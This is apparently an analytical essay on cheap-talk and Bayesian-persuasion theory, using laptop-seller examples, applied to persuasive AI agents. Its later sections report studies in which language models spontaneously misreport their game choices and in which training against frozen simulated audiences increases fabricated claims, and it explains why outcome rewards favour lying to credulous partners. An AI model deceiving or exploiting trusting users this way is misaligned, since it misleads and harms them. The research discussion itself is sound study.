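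Customers still buy the right amount on average across all assistants. But customers need 0.5 on average whichever kind of assistant they get, and they buy an average of 0.525 when the assistant is biased and 0.475 when it is unbiased. The biased assistants' average loss is about 0.032, down from 0.041 when customers knew their bias. They gain because customers can't tell them from unbiased assistants, who could give exact and credible advice if customers recognised them. A person talking to a trained sales agent often can't tell whether it is biased either, because the agent's reward isn't public.

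In *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sayin and Başar (2019) cite two studies in which the bias is not common knowledge. But in both studies the sender commits in advance to a rule for its messages, so the results do not apply to cheap talk.

### More senders and more dimensions

If two senders both know *θ*, the receiver can compare their reports and respond to any disagreement with an action that both senders would hate. Each sender then has a reason to report *θ* honestly as long as it expects the other to do so. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders" and doubts that it is robust. If each sender occasionally misperceives the state, a disagreement may be an innocent mistake, and the receiver can no longer justify that response. With such errors and large enough biases, no fully honest equilibrium exists in one dimension.

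Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when the facts have more than one dimension, several senders can typically reveal everything, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose a laptop's power and screen size both matter, and one assistant exaggerates the power that customers need while another exaggerates the screen size. The customer can ask each assistant about the dimension in which it has no stake. More generally, each sender reports on a direction in which it has no bias, and together the reports reveal all the facts.

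This requires the senders' biases to point along different lines. Two copies of an agent trained on the same reward would not meet this condition, because they would have the same bias. It also helps if every combination of reports is possible. If no laptop can be both very powerful and very large, the assistant who wants to sell power can understate the screen size the customer needs, to leave room for more power. Wolitzky credits Ambrus and Takahashi with showing that robust full honesty fails when the possible states form a smooth, bounded region.

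Extra dimensions can help a single sender too. A seller who only wants a sale can still credibly say which of two products is better if it earns the same from either. In Wolitzky's example, this advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

### Longer conversations

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, found that letting the receiver talk back can help even though it has no private information, because two people talking can produce a random event that neither controls. Each names a number from 0 to 8 at the same moment, and they take the remainder after dividing the sum by 9. If either of them chooses at random, all nine remainders are equally likely.

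With a bias of 0.1, the conversation runs as follows:

1. The assistant says whether the customer needs more than 0.2. If not, the customer buys 0.1.
2. If the customer needs more, they run the lottery. With probability 4/9 the conversation ends, and the customer buys 0.6.
3. With probability 5/9 the assistant also says whether the customer needs more than 0.4. The customer buys 0.3 or 0.7.

An assistant whose customer needs exactly 0.2 would ideally have the customer buy 0.3. If it says "below 0.2", the customer buys 0.1 and the assistant loses 0.04. If it says "above 0.2", there is a 5/9 chance that the customer buys exactly 0.3 and a 4/9 chance that the customer buys 0.6, in which case the assistant loses 0.09. Its average loss is again 0.04. An assistant with a low-need customer tells the truth because lying risks a purchase far above its ideal.

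The extra talk reduces the customer's average loss only from 0.0308 to 0.0300. According to Wolitzky, Goltsman and colleagues proved that when the bias is below 1/8, not even a trusted mediator who deliberately garbled the messages could do better than this kind of conversation. Conversation matters more when interests are further apart. Krishna and Morgan constructed another exchange that conveys information up to a bias of about 0.354, whereas a single message conveys nothing once the bias reaches 0.25. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) worked out which payoffs unlimited conversation can support in any two-person game where one side is better informed. The upper limit of 1/4 therefore applies only to single messages.

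### Which equilibrium to expect

The condition on *N* gives only the maximum number of messages. There is also an equilibrium for every smaller number, down to babbling, which has one. The theory is therefore consistent with both a customer who listens to the assistant and one who ignores it. Economists usually assume the most informative equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel's reason was that both parties prefer it before the sender learns the state.

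In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) find this unconvincing because senders in different states disagree about which equilibrium is best. For example, with a bias of 0.1, an assistant whose customer needs 0.4 would like them to buy 0.5. The customer buys that amount when they ignore the assistant, but buys 0.65 in the two-message equilibrium.

The usual ways of eliminating implausible equilibria do not work here. They restrict what a receiver may believe after an unexpected message, but a babbling sender can choose at random among all the messages, so none is unexpected. A stricter test by the economist Joseph Farrell eliminates too much, ruling out every equilibrium in the uniform, squared-loss model whenever there is more than one.

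Chen and colleagues propose a different test, which an equilibrium fails if a sender in the lowest state would want to prove its state if it could. In the babbling equilibrium with a bias of 0.1, a sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.1 but gets 0.5. Proving its state would bring the action down to 0, which is much closer to what it wants, so babbling fails. In the two-message equilibrium, the sender gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so it would not want to prove its state. Under a regularity condition that this model satisfies, only the most informative equilibrium passes.

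They support the test by adding a small chance that the sender is always honest and the receiver always believes it, or a small reduction in the sender's payoff for lying. As these additions shrink towards zero, only equilibria that pass the test remain, provided that higher states go with higher messages and higher messages with higher actions. I find the test sensible, but this support for it depends on a little honesty that pure cheap talk does not contain.

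Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach the same equilibrium through a learning process in which each party repeatedly adopts its best response to the other. They assume that both parties share an ordering of the messages from low to high and never act against it. Take the assistant with a bias of 0.1 and two words, "low" and "high", and suppose it switches to "high" at a needed power of *c*. The customer's best purchases are *c*/2 and (1 + *c*)/2. The assistant's best response to those purchases is to switch at

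*c*/2 + 0.15.

Starting from 0.5, the switching point moves to 0.4, then 0.35, then 0.325, and approaches 0.3. Starting from 0, where the assistant always says "high", it moves to 0.15, then 0.225, and approaches 0.3 from below.

Whether the assistant moves away from always saying "high" depends on how the customer would interpret "low", which the assistant never says. Because of the shared ordering, the customer would take "low" to mean the lowest possible need, and this gives some assistants a reason to start saying it. If the customer ignored both words, the assistant would have no reason to change, and the two would remain in babbling. The result therefore gives some reason to expect informative talk between parties who already share a language, but much less reason to expect it between programs that start with meaningless signals.

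For less simple models with many states and actions, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* that finding the sender's best equilibrium, even approximately, is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Deciding whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling does is also NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable when the receiver has only two actions, such as buying or not buying, or when the number of states is fixed.

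## Persuasion without false statements

The shop assistant would have liked to commit to a rule for what to say before learning the facts. A sender who can do this does not have to choose full honesty. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out which rule is best for such a sender.

In their model, the sender first chooses a rule for turning facts into messages, which may involve chance, and the receiver learns the rule. The rule is then applied to the facts to produce a message. The receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts. The sender has *commitment*, meaning that it fixes the rule before it knows the facts and cannot depart from it afterwards. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes persuasion in this sense, which changes only what people know, from influencing them by changing their incentives or making an action easier.

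### The best rule for the laptop seller

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor facing a judge, uses the same numbers as the laptop example. Suppose the seller announces that it will label every sound laptop "recommended", along with a fraction *x* of the faulty ones. When the buyer sees the label, their belief that the laptop is sound is again 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*). This is at least one half as long as 0.7*x* is no more than 0.3, so the seller sets *x* to 3/7.

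Out of 100 laptops, the label then goes on all 30 sound ones and on 30 of the 70 faulty ones. The buyer believes that a labeled laptop has exactly a one-half chance of being sound, and the model assumes that a buyer who is indifferent buys. The seller therefore sells 60% of its laptops, twice as many as an honest seller, even though the buyer knows that 70% of the laptops are faulty and that the seller designed the rule to sell as many as possible.

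No other rule sells more, because the buyer's beliefs must still average 0.3, and the average would be higher if more than 60% of them were at 0.5 or above. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so for any set of beliefs and frequencies that averages to the prior, some rule produces it. They also show that no other form of communication with a rational receiver earns the sender more than commitment does. So if a laptop seller regularly sells more than 60% of its stock, its buyers must be misreading its messages.

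The seller labels every sound laptop, since leaving one unlabelled would lose a sale, so a buyer who sees no label knows the laptop is faulty. A buyer who sees the label is only just willing to buy, because if the buyer were any more confident, the seller could label a few more faulty laptops and still sell them.

### Finding the answer on a graph

On a graph of the seller's payoff against the buyer's belief, the payoff is 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1. A rule with two messages splits the prior into two possible beliefs, each with a point on the graph. The seller's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those points.

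The best line for a prior of 0.3 runs from a belief of 0 and a payoff of 0 to a belief of 0.5 and a payoff of 1. Its height at 0.3 is 0.6. Repeating this for every prior gives the graph's *concave envelope*, the lowest curve that is never below the graph and never bends upwards. In the laptop example, the envelope is twice the prior up to 0.5 and 1 after that.

Commitment helps the seller wherever the envelope is above the original graph, which here is at any prior strictly between 0 and 0.5. At a prior of 0.3, buyers already refuse, so the seller loses nothing by making some of them certain that their laptop is faulty. Doing so lets it make the other buyers confident enough to buy.

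### Is this kind of influence innocent?

The seller can replace "recommended" with "passed our test", using a test that passes every sound laptop and 3/7 of the faulty ones. Every statement is true, and the buyer's decisions stay the same. They would also stay the same if the label were "sound" and the buyer knew the labelling rule. By Sobel's definition, however, the seller would be lying about the faulty laptops labelled "sound", which make up 30% of its stock.

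In the seller's defence, the buyer knows how the test works and correctly believes that half of the laptops that pass are sound. A buyer who distrusts the test can ignore it and be no worse off than without it. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* takes this favourable view in its ethics statement, which describes the framework as focused on "truthful, welfare-improving persuasion".

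But the buyer gains nothing from the test either. Selling a faulty laptop transfers 1 from the buyer to the seller, so once all the sound laptops sell, the two parties' average payoffs always add up to 0.6. The seller's policy decides how they share it:

| Seller's policy | Buyer | Seller's average | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Believes every claim | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Test that passes 3/7 of faulty laptops | Knows the rule | 0.6 | 0 |
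| Always "sound" | Believes every claim | 1 | −0.4 |

*Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2024) gives another case where the sender gets the whole benefit. A company cares only about whether a project is profitable, while its consultant cares only about whether it is sustainable. The consultant's best reporting rule raises her own expected payoff from 0.35 to 0.95. The company gets 0.6 with or without her report.

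A wrong prior can help or hurt the receiver. A buyer who thinks only 20% of laptops are sound won't buy unless the test passes at most a quarter of the faulty ones. If the seller designs the test for this buyer, he gains 0.125 on average. If the buyer thinks 40% are sound, the seller can pass two thirds of the faulty laptops, and the buyer loses about 0.17. Senkov and Kerman prove a similar result for a receiver who overlooks the link between profitability and sustainability. The mistake helps the receiver only if it leads him to underestimate how often his interests and the sender's coincide.

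A more serious objection is that the defence relies on the buyer knowing the rule, which a true message does not ensure. "Passed our test" would still be true if the test passed every laptop. A buyer who assumed the test caught faults would then buy every laptop and lose 0.4 on average, just as if the seller had lied. Someone checking the seller's messages for false statements would find none in either case.

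Under Sobel's definition, whether "passed" is deceptive depends on what the seller knows. If the seller knows that a laptop is faulty and could have reported a failure, "passed" is deceptive, because it leaves the buyer's belief that the laptop works at 0.5 instead of 0. If the seller knows only the test result, it has nothing more accurate to report, and any fault lies in the earlier choice of a weak test. I would call the seller's influence innocent only when the buyer knows the pass rates, and even then the buyer gets a poor bargain.

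### What is left without commitment

If nothing holds the seller to its rule, it can report that a failed laptop passed, and it earns zero, as it did with cheap talk. Commitment is therefore worth 0.6 to this seller.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, developed the theory behind that zero. A sender has *transparent motives* if it wants the same thing whatever the facts are. An agent that is rewarded when its partner takes one particular action has motives of this kind.

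Lipnowski and Ravid prove that such a sender can get a payoff better than silence in a cheap-talk equilibrium if and only if there is some rule for sending messages under which, if the sender could commit to it, every message would earn at least that payoff. The sender can make its most favourable messages less informative until they earn no more than the others, which removes the temptation to overuse them. It has no similar way to raise the payoff from a message that earns too little.

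As the first section showed, the laptop seller's worst message always earns nothing. On the graph, a seller with commitment can join any two points, but a cheap-talk seller can join only points at the same height, and no such line raises the payoff at 0.3 above zero.

A second laptop changes the result completely, because the seller can then credibly compare the two, as in Wolitzky's example. Suppose each laptop is independently sound with probability 0.3, the buyer wants only one, and the seller earns 1 whichever it sells. The seller names the better laptop, choosing at random if they are equally good. The laptop it names is sound unless both are faulty, so the probability that it is sound is

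1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

The buyer therefore always buys the named laptop, so the seller makes a sale every time without any commitment. Lipnowski and Ravid show that in a similar model with many products, naming the best one is the best equilibrium for both the seller and the buyer. In this example, though, the buyer gains only 0.02 on average.

If the seller earned 1 from laptop A but only 0.9 from laptop B, it would be tempted to name A every time. Even the worst message under the honest rule earns 0.9, so by the theorem the seller can earn 0.9 in equilibrium. It does this by naming A in an extra 1% of cases where both laptops are faulty, which lowers the buyer's belief after "A" to exactly one half. The buyer then buys A only 90% of the time, so either name earns the seller 0.9. With commitment, the seller could earn 0.96 by naming A in 60% of cases and B in the rest.

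This illustrates their more general result. With finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior, the sender either already gets its best possible outcome through cheap talk or would do strictly better with commitment.

### When does a trained model have commitment?

Kamenica and Gentzkow list several settings where commitment is realistic. The US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Schools fix their grading policies in advance, and drug companies register trials before collecting data. The sender may even keep a result private, provided the receiver knows which test it ran and can verify whatever it does say. Babichenko and colleagues consider commitment an unreasonable assumption in many other settings, which are better described as informal talk.

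A trained model seems at first to have commitment automatically. Once training ends, its weights determine the probability of each answer in each situation, and a rule in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sense is such a set of probabilities. The model can't make an exception for a tempting customer, because its behavior with such customers is already part of the rule. If the same weights serve thousands of people, the rule's pass rate can also be measured.

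However, a model with fixed weights does not necessarily follow a fixed rule, because a company can change how often it recommends faulty products by giving it new instructions. Customers also have to know the rule, and each of them normally sees only their own conversation. They could learn it from published measurements of the model running with its deployed instructions, or from a reputation built up over many dealings.

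A model that is committed to a rule after training may have learned that rule under different conditions. An outcome reward would lead the seller to the 3/7 rule only if the buyers in training responded to its whole policy and stopped buying once it passed too many faulty laptops. If the buyer is frozen and trusts the word "passed", the reward favors passing every laptop. Fixing the seller's weights afterwards then commits it to a rule that no informed buyer would accept. A simple learner that adjusts each message to the buyer's current response is in the same position as a cheap-talk sender.

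### Experiments that train or test persuaders

Researchers studied this problem in learning programs before they studied it in language models. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways one learning agent can influence another, by changing its rewards or by changing what it observes. The second is information design, which Lin and colleagues applied in 2023 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn at once. Li and colleagues credit that work with a compact version of the sender's problem, in which the sender maximises its own payoff on condition that the receiver is always willing to follow its recommendations. For the laptop seller, this *obedience constraint* is 0.3 − 0.7*x* ≥ 0.

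Li and colleagues suggest that in a long interaction, the two learners come to know each other's strategies, which resembles commitment. I think this is only partly right, because a buyer who knows the seller's current habits still has no assurance that the seller won't change them when doing so would benefit the seller.

Their own method uses language models as both sender and receiver, in scenarios such as a professor writing a recommendation letter to an employer. It searches for better prompts for each side in turn, so the sender can control things like how much detail the letter includes. They report that the method reproduces the classic theoretical results.

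He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, object that this method writes the sender's rule into the receiver's prompt, so the receiver knows the rule before the conversation starts. In their alternative, the persuader describes its own honesty in the message. A car seller might tell the buyer to assume an 80% chance that the seller would lie if the car were bad. The persuader can then lead the receiver through the resulting calculation.

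When DeepSeek-V3.1 was the persuader and was given the payoffs and priors, messages that included the calculation succeeded 98% of the time on average. A version in everyday language succeeded 83% of the time, and two ordinary persuasion methods succeeded 58% and 56% of the time. On a larger set of 1,000 scenarios, with a receiver familiar with Bayesian persuasion, messages with the calculation succeeded 98% of the time and the simpler of the ordinary methods succeeded 21% of the time.

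These results don't show that describing a rule can replace commitment. The description is cheap talk, and the receiver can't check it. A laptop seller could announce the 3/7 rule, recommend every laptop anyway, and sell all of them to a buyer who believed the announcement. The 98% success rate is also suspiciously high. If a receiver would refuse by default, the best rule must produce some refusals, as the laptop test does 40% of the time.

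In a further test, He and colleagues gave receivers who knew about Bayesian persuasion three versions of the argument. The correct calculation succeeded 80% of the time, one irrelevant to the decision 75%, and an incorrect one 56%. They conclude that the calculations' air of authority accounted for more of the advantage than correct reasoning did. In a separate comparison, 25 AI researchers preferred the Bayesian messages 63% of the time, and some said the calculations gave "a sense of authority" even when they had not fully checked them. He and colleagues warn that widespread use could make people sceptical of such announcements.

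In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You used an outcome reward to train a small Llama model, the sender, to argue for a claim. A larger frozen Llama model, the receiver, then chose a position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The reward was the score of that position minus the score the sender would have had without persuasion. The receiver's inputs included the message and the prior, but not the sender's policy. Over three rounds of argument, training raised the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points, while DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, achieved 1.27. The gains carried over to two other receivers not used in training.

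This setup uses the mathematics of Bayesian persuasion without the condition that makes the influence defensible, which is that the receiver's beliefs must average to its prior. The receiver did not know the sender's policy and could not adapt to it, so nothing enforced this condition, and some receivers seem to have violated it. If a Bayesian receiver reports its average belief rounded to the nearest of the seven points, a persuader can gain only from the rounding, and that gain always averages less than one point. But DeepSeek-R1 moved one receiver, Mistral-7B, by an average of 1.48 points with a single message.

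Cheng and You classified the persuaders' messages by strategy and found that appeals to evidence, credibility and impact were the most common. These labels do not indicate whether the evidence was true.

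## Naive receivers and partners that do not adapt

Bayesian persuasion assumes that the buyer knows the seller's rule, but many buyers are *naive receivers*, who take messages at their literal meaning whatever the sender's incentives. A seller can profit from naive receivers even when other buyers are not fooled by its claims, and a program in training may interact only with naive receivers.

### How many steps ahead people think

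In an equilibrium, everyone correctly anticipates what everyone else will do. *Level-k* models assume instead that people stop after a few steps of reasoning. For communication, the steps usually start from honesty. A level-0 sender tells the truth, and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender says whatever works best on a level-0 receiver, and a level-1 receiver responds as well as possible to a level-1 sender. Level 2 repeats the process, and so on. (Papers differ in how they number the receivers.)

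In the laptop example, the process soon stops. A level-1 seller says "sound" every time. A level-1 buyer expects this and never buys, so a level-2 seller gains nothing from either word.

It goes on longer for the shop assistant with a bias of 0.1, who wants customers to buy slightly more power than they need:

| Level | Assistant reports | Customer buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The true need | The amount reported |
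| 1 | The true need plus 0.1 | The report minus 0.1 |
| 2 | The true need plus 0.2 | The report minus 0.2 |

No fixed correction lasts in equilibrium, but people who reason only a few steps ahead settle on one, and the reports then still carry a lot of information. Some information is lost at the top of the scale because reports can't go above 1. A level-1 assistant reports 1 for every customer who needs more than 0.9, and a level-2 assistant does so for every customer who needs more than 0.825. Below those points, a customer of the same level can work out the need almost exactly. In the best equilibrium, by comparison, the assistant could convey only whether the need was above or below 0.3.

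A customer who is one step behind the assistant may not suffer much either. A level-0 customer who meets a level-1 assistant usually buys 0.1 too much, which hurts the customer less than relying on two coarse messages, as the third section showed. Credulity harms the laptop buyer far more, because the laptop seller wants a sale however bad the laptop is, while the assistant wants to sell at most 0.1 too much.

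*Cognitive-hierarchy* models, which Colin Camerer and two colleagues introduced in 2004, let each person respond to a mixture of lower levels instead of a single one. Suppose a buyer thinks that a fraction *x* of sellers always say "sound" and the rest are honest. This buyer buys after hearing "sound" as long as *x* is no more than 3/7, by the same calculation as for the seller's test in the previous section. A buyer can therefore know that some sellers lie and still be too trusting. A buyer who guesses that 40% of sellers lie will buy, but if 80% actually do, only about 35% of the laptops called "sound" are sound, and the buyer loses 0.30 per purchase on average.

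### Lies that fool only some opponents

In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) studied how a message that does not itself affect the payoffs can deceive an enemy. He started from the Allies' feint at Calais in 1944, before they landed in Normandy. If both sides were fully rational and each wanted the other to fail, the defender would ignore anything the attacker announced. Crawford added players of limited rationality and worked out how rational players respond to them.

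In a simplified version, an attacker announces which of two beaches it will attack, then attacks either one. The attack succeeds if the defender is at the other beach. Suppose 60% of defenders believe announcements, 10% always assume the opposite and 30% are rational. The attacker doesn't know which kind it faces.

In equilibrium, a rational attacker then lies. Rational defenders expect the lie and go to the unannounced beach, as long as few attackers are naively truthful. The lie fools only the naive defenders, but by beating them the attacker wins 60% of the time, compared with 40% if it told the truth.

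Now suppose only 40% of defenders are believers, 10% assume the opposite of what they are told, and half are rational. If the rational defenders always went to the unannounced beach, attackers would win 60% of the time by telling the truth, so they would switch to honesty. In equilibrium, attackers lie half the time, and rational defenders go to the unannounced beach 80% of the time. Attackers who lie then win 50% of the time, because they beat the 40% who believe them and a fifth of the rational half. Attackers who tell the truth also win 50% of the time. Believers no longer lose more often than anyone else, because the rational defenders make lying too risky for attackers to rely on. Crawford's model has some equilibria in which rational players exploit naive ones and others in which rational players' behaviour protects everybody.

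### A few believers among the laptop buyers

Laptop buyers do not have this protection. Suppose a share *n* of them believe every claim and the rest are Bayesians who know the seller's policy. The seller cannot tell them apart. When it has a faulty laptop, saying "faulty" earns 0 and saying "sound" earns at least *n*, so it always says "sound" if there are any believers. The Bayesian buyers know this, so they keep their belief that the laptop is sound at 0.3 and refuse to buy. The seller earns *n*, and each believer loses 0.4 on average.

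A seller whom everyone knew to be honest would sell its sound laptops to both groups and earn 0.3. The lying seller earns less than that when fewer than 30% of buyers are believers. With 10% believers, it earns 0.1. It would then be better off if it could prove its honesty in advance, but without proof it gains from lying about every faulty laptop.

Lying compares even less favourably with commitment. A seller committed to the test that passes 3/7 of faulty laptops earns 0.6, because both believers and Bayesian buyers buy whatever passes. A seller who always says "sound" earns more only when more than 60% of buyers are believers.

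The sceptical buyers can't protect the believers, because they refuse to buy no matter what the seller says. The seller therefore loses nothing by lying to them, so even one believer in a hundred is enough to make lying the best policy. In the invasion, by contrast, the attacker can lose by lying, because a rational defender who sees through the lie defeats an attack that might have succeeded with an honest announcement.

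### Do people believe too much?

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested the third section's cheap-talk model in the laboratory. A sender learned which of five possible values was true and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose an action. Messages were more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than they would in that equilibrium.

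Economists call this *over-communication*, and level-k models with an honest starting point predict it. Receivers trusted messages more than equilibrium theory predicts, but senders did not profit much from this. The average payoffs of both senders and receivers were very close to those in the most informative equilibrium, possibly because receivers who rely on a message get more information but also more of the sender's exaggeration.

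Wang, Spezio and Camerer found over-communication again in 2010, in a game where the receiver had to match the true state and the sender had a reason to exaggerate. They also tracked the senders' eye movements, and the payoffs that senders looked at fitted level-k reasoning. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment in Taiwan and got similar results with the original five states. When the same people then played a simpler version with three states, their play was closer to equilibrium, and Hsieh and Wang classified more of the senders as level 2. Some apparent trust may therefore result from the difficulty of thinking the game through.

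Cai and Wang also fitted an alternative to level-k reasoning, a model in which people make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. Another possible explanation is that senders dislike lying, which would make messages more informative even if nobody were naive.

People can also learn from being misled, which a training partner with fixed responses cannot do. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private preferences competed to influence one receiver. The senders consistently exaggerated, though their messages still conveyed more information than equilibrium predicts. Over time, the exaggeration grew and communication broke down.

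### What training finds in a frozen partner

As the first section explained, training against a frozen partner amounts to computing a best response to it. This is easiest to state for the kind of learner described in *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2024). The learner keeps a running estimate of how much each message earns in each situation, usually sends the message with the highest estimate, and experiments less over time. If its rewards depend only on its own actions, known results guarantee that it converges to an optimal policy. The guarantee no longer holds when the partner is learning too.

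A frozen partner meets this condition, which is why the laptop seller facing a trusting buyer learned to say "sound" every time. The same is true of any seller whose reward depends only on what the partner does, if the partner sees only the message. Each message then has a fixed value whatever the facts are, so the seller does best by always sending the most valuable one. Honesty can at most tie with lying, as it does when two different messages earn exactly the same. If the partner is credulous about some kind of claim, training teaches the seller to exploit that. A fixed bargaining partner who believes whatever limit the other side states has the same weakness.

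The argument fails if the partner can check the facts, because a false "sound" then earns less than a true one. It also fails if the sender's reward depends on the facts, as the shop assistant's does. An assistant trained against a customer who always buys 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high" learns to say "low" for needs below 0.3 and "high" for needs above it. Training therefore reaches the equilibrium from the third section even though the customer never adapts.

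Vora and Kulkarni (2020), in *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, ask how a receiver should fix its responses in advance. The receiver announces how it will interpret every message, and the sender then sends whatever message suits it best. The receiver accepts only some answers so that it can recover the truth exactly in as many cases as possible.

Wolitzky's example with four possible needs (0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4) and a bias of 3/16 illustrates why. If the customer believes every report, the assistant reports each of the lower three needs as one step higher, and only the customer who needs 3/4 gets the right laptop. Suppose instead that the customer accepts only "0" and "1/2" and walks away after any other report, which the assistant considers worse than any purchase. The assistant now reports honestly to a customer who needs 0, because a purchase of 1/2 would be further from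 what it wants than a purchase of 0. It also reports honestly to a customer who needs 1/2. The customer therefore gets the right laptop in two cases out of four instead of one.

A frozen partner can therefore be hard to exploit, but only if someone has designed its responses with the sender's incentives in mind. Developers who use an ordinary language model as the buyer, juror or voter usually have not done this.

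### When training does not find the lie

Training can't reward a profitable lie that the program never tries. Suppose the seller initially calls a faulty laptop "sound" once in 10,000 times. In 1,000 practice sales of faulty laptops, it has only about a 10% chance of telling the lie at all.

The lie must also earn more than the best honest message. The seller with two laptops in the previous section makes a sale every time by honestly naming the better one, so no lie can do better. But a program that has learned only clumsy honest pitches may still gain from lying.

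Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, measured how often language models lie before anyone trains them to win. They tested eight models, all now old, in games with two players and two options. The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model chose first, then wrote the other player a message in its own words, and then the other player chose. The prompts did not mention deception. Taylor and Bergen counted a trial as deceptive if the message indicated the option the model had not chosen, and ran 144 trials per model in each condition.

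| Condition | Deceptive trials, all eight models | Llama 3 70b | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 217 of 1,152 | 71 | 23 |
| Same game, but the other player has already chosen | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| All payoffs are zero | 64 | 32 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt, where both can do best together | 172 | 61 | 19 |
| Matching Pennies, with a reminder that lying is wrong | 108 | 58 | 0 |

The most informative comparison changed the turn order so that the message could no longer influence anyone, while the payoffs stayed the same. Deception fell by more than three quarters, and the drop was significant for five of the eight models. Those five models' false messages were therefore not just random errors about which option they had picked.

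Stag Hunt fits the rational account less well, because only one model deceived significantly less there than in Matching Pennies. In 164 of the 172 cases, the model announced the option that would give both players the highest payoff if both chose it, but picked the safe one. Taylor and Bergen suggest that this was caution, which could still serve the model's own interest.

They also report that models with better scores on a mathematics test adjusted their deception more between these two games, with a correlation of 0.81. But that correlation is based on only seven models, and the other two comparisons showed no significant correlation. Differences between individual models look more important than any general link with ability. For example, the reminder about lying eliminated deception in GPT-4 Turbo but barely affected Llama 3 70b.

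Nobody trained these models on the results of the games, so the study does not show what an outcome reward would do. But several models already misreported their choices when doing so would have benefited them against a trusting opponent. Training could therefore reinforce such messages from the start, rather than only after they appeared by accident.

### Sales pitches, speeches and posts for a fixed audience

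In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source material. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, but kept the audience unchanged throughout.

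GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items in each task. For pitches, it looked for possible unfair or deceptive practices under US consumer law. For speeches and posts, it looked for numbers that were not in the source. The table compares each trained model with its original version, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | False claims before | False claims after |
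|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases. A second training method, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, gave the same pattern. Under that method, 4.79% of Qwen's posts contained invented numbers, nearly three times the original rate, and Qwen's win rate was 57.5%.

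The paper's abstract makes success and deception look more closely linked than they are. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different methods of training Llama. The method with the larger sales gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%, or about one or two extra pitches in 1,024. The abstract's figures for votes and disinformation come from different models as well as different methods.

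The table also doesn't support a simple trade of honesty for success. Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by more than half, but its sales barely rose. Llama's posts became more popular while their invented numbers decreased, so a higher rate of fabrication does not explain their greater appeal.

The method of selection may partly explain the small increases. If 2.28% of pitches are misleading, at most about 4.5% of pairs contain one, so at most about 4.5% of winning pitches would be misleading even if the audience preferred the misleading pitch every time. El and Zou also went through the training examples only once, so training could not build on lies that had worked before. The Old Bailey prosecutor in the first section, whose fabrications increased far more, was trained for 100 steps. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but repeated reinforcement gives a successful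 lie much more opportunity to spread.

The audience was also unusually easy to deceive. The simulated customers saw the two pitches but not the product descriptions, and they never received the products, so they could not tell when a Llama or Qwen pitch included a made-up claim that a watch had a silicone case. This is the frozen partner who sees only the message and therefore treats a false claim the same way as a true one with the same wording. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

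They repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. When trained on the winning message alone, the models again beat their original versions in all six cases, but false claims fell in three of them. Invented numbers in Qwen's posts, which had more than doubled with the first audience, fell by 12%. With the second training method, they still rose, from 2.70% to 4.79%.

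The measurements before training show how noisy these rates are. An untrained model gets the same instructions whichever audience will read its messages, so its rate of false claims should be about the same in both sets of experiments. Llama's untrained rate for posts was 7.78% in one set and 5.86% in the other, a larger difference than most of the changes in the table. The checker is also crude, because it counts a correct figure from outside the article as disinformation but misses false statements without numbers. People agreed with its verdict on misleading pitches in 18 of 20 cases, but that sample is too small to validate changes of a fraction of a percentage point.

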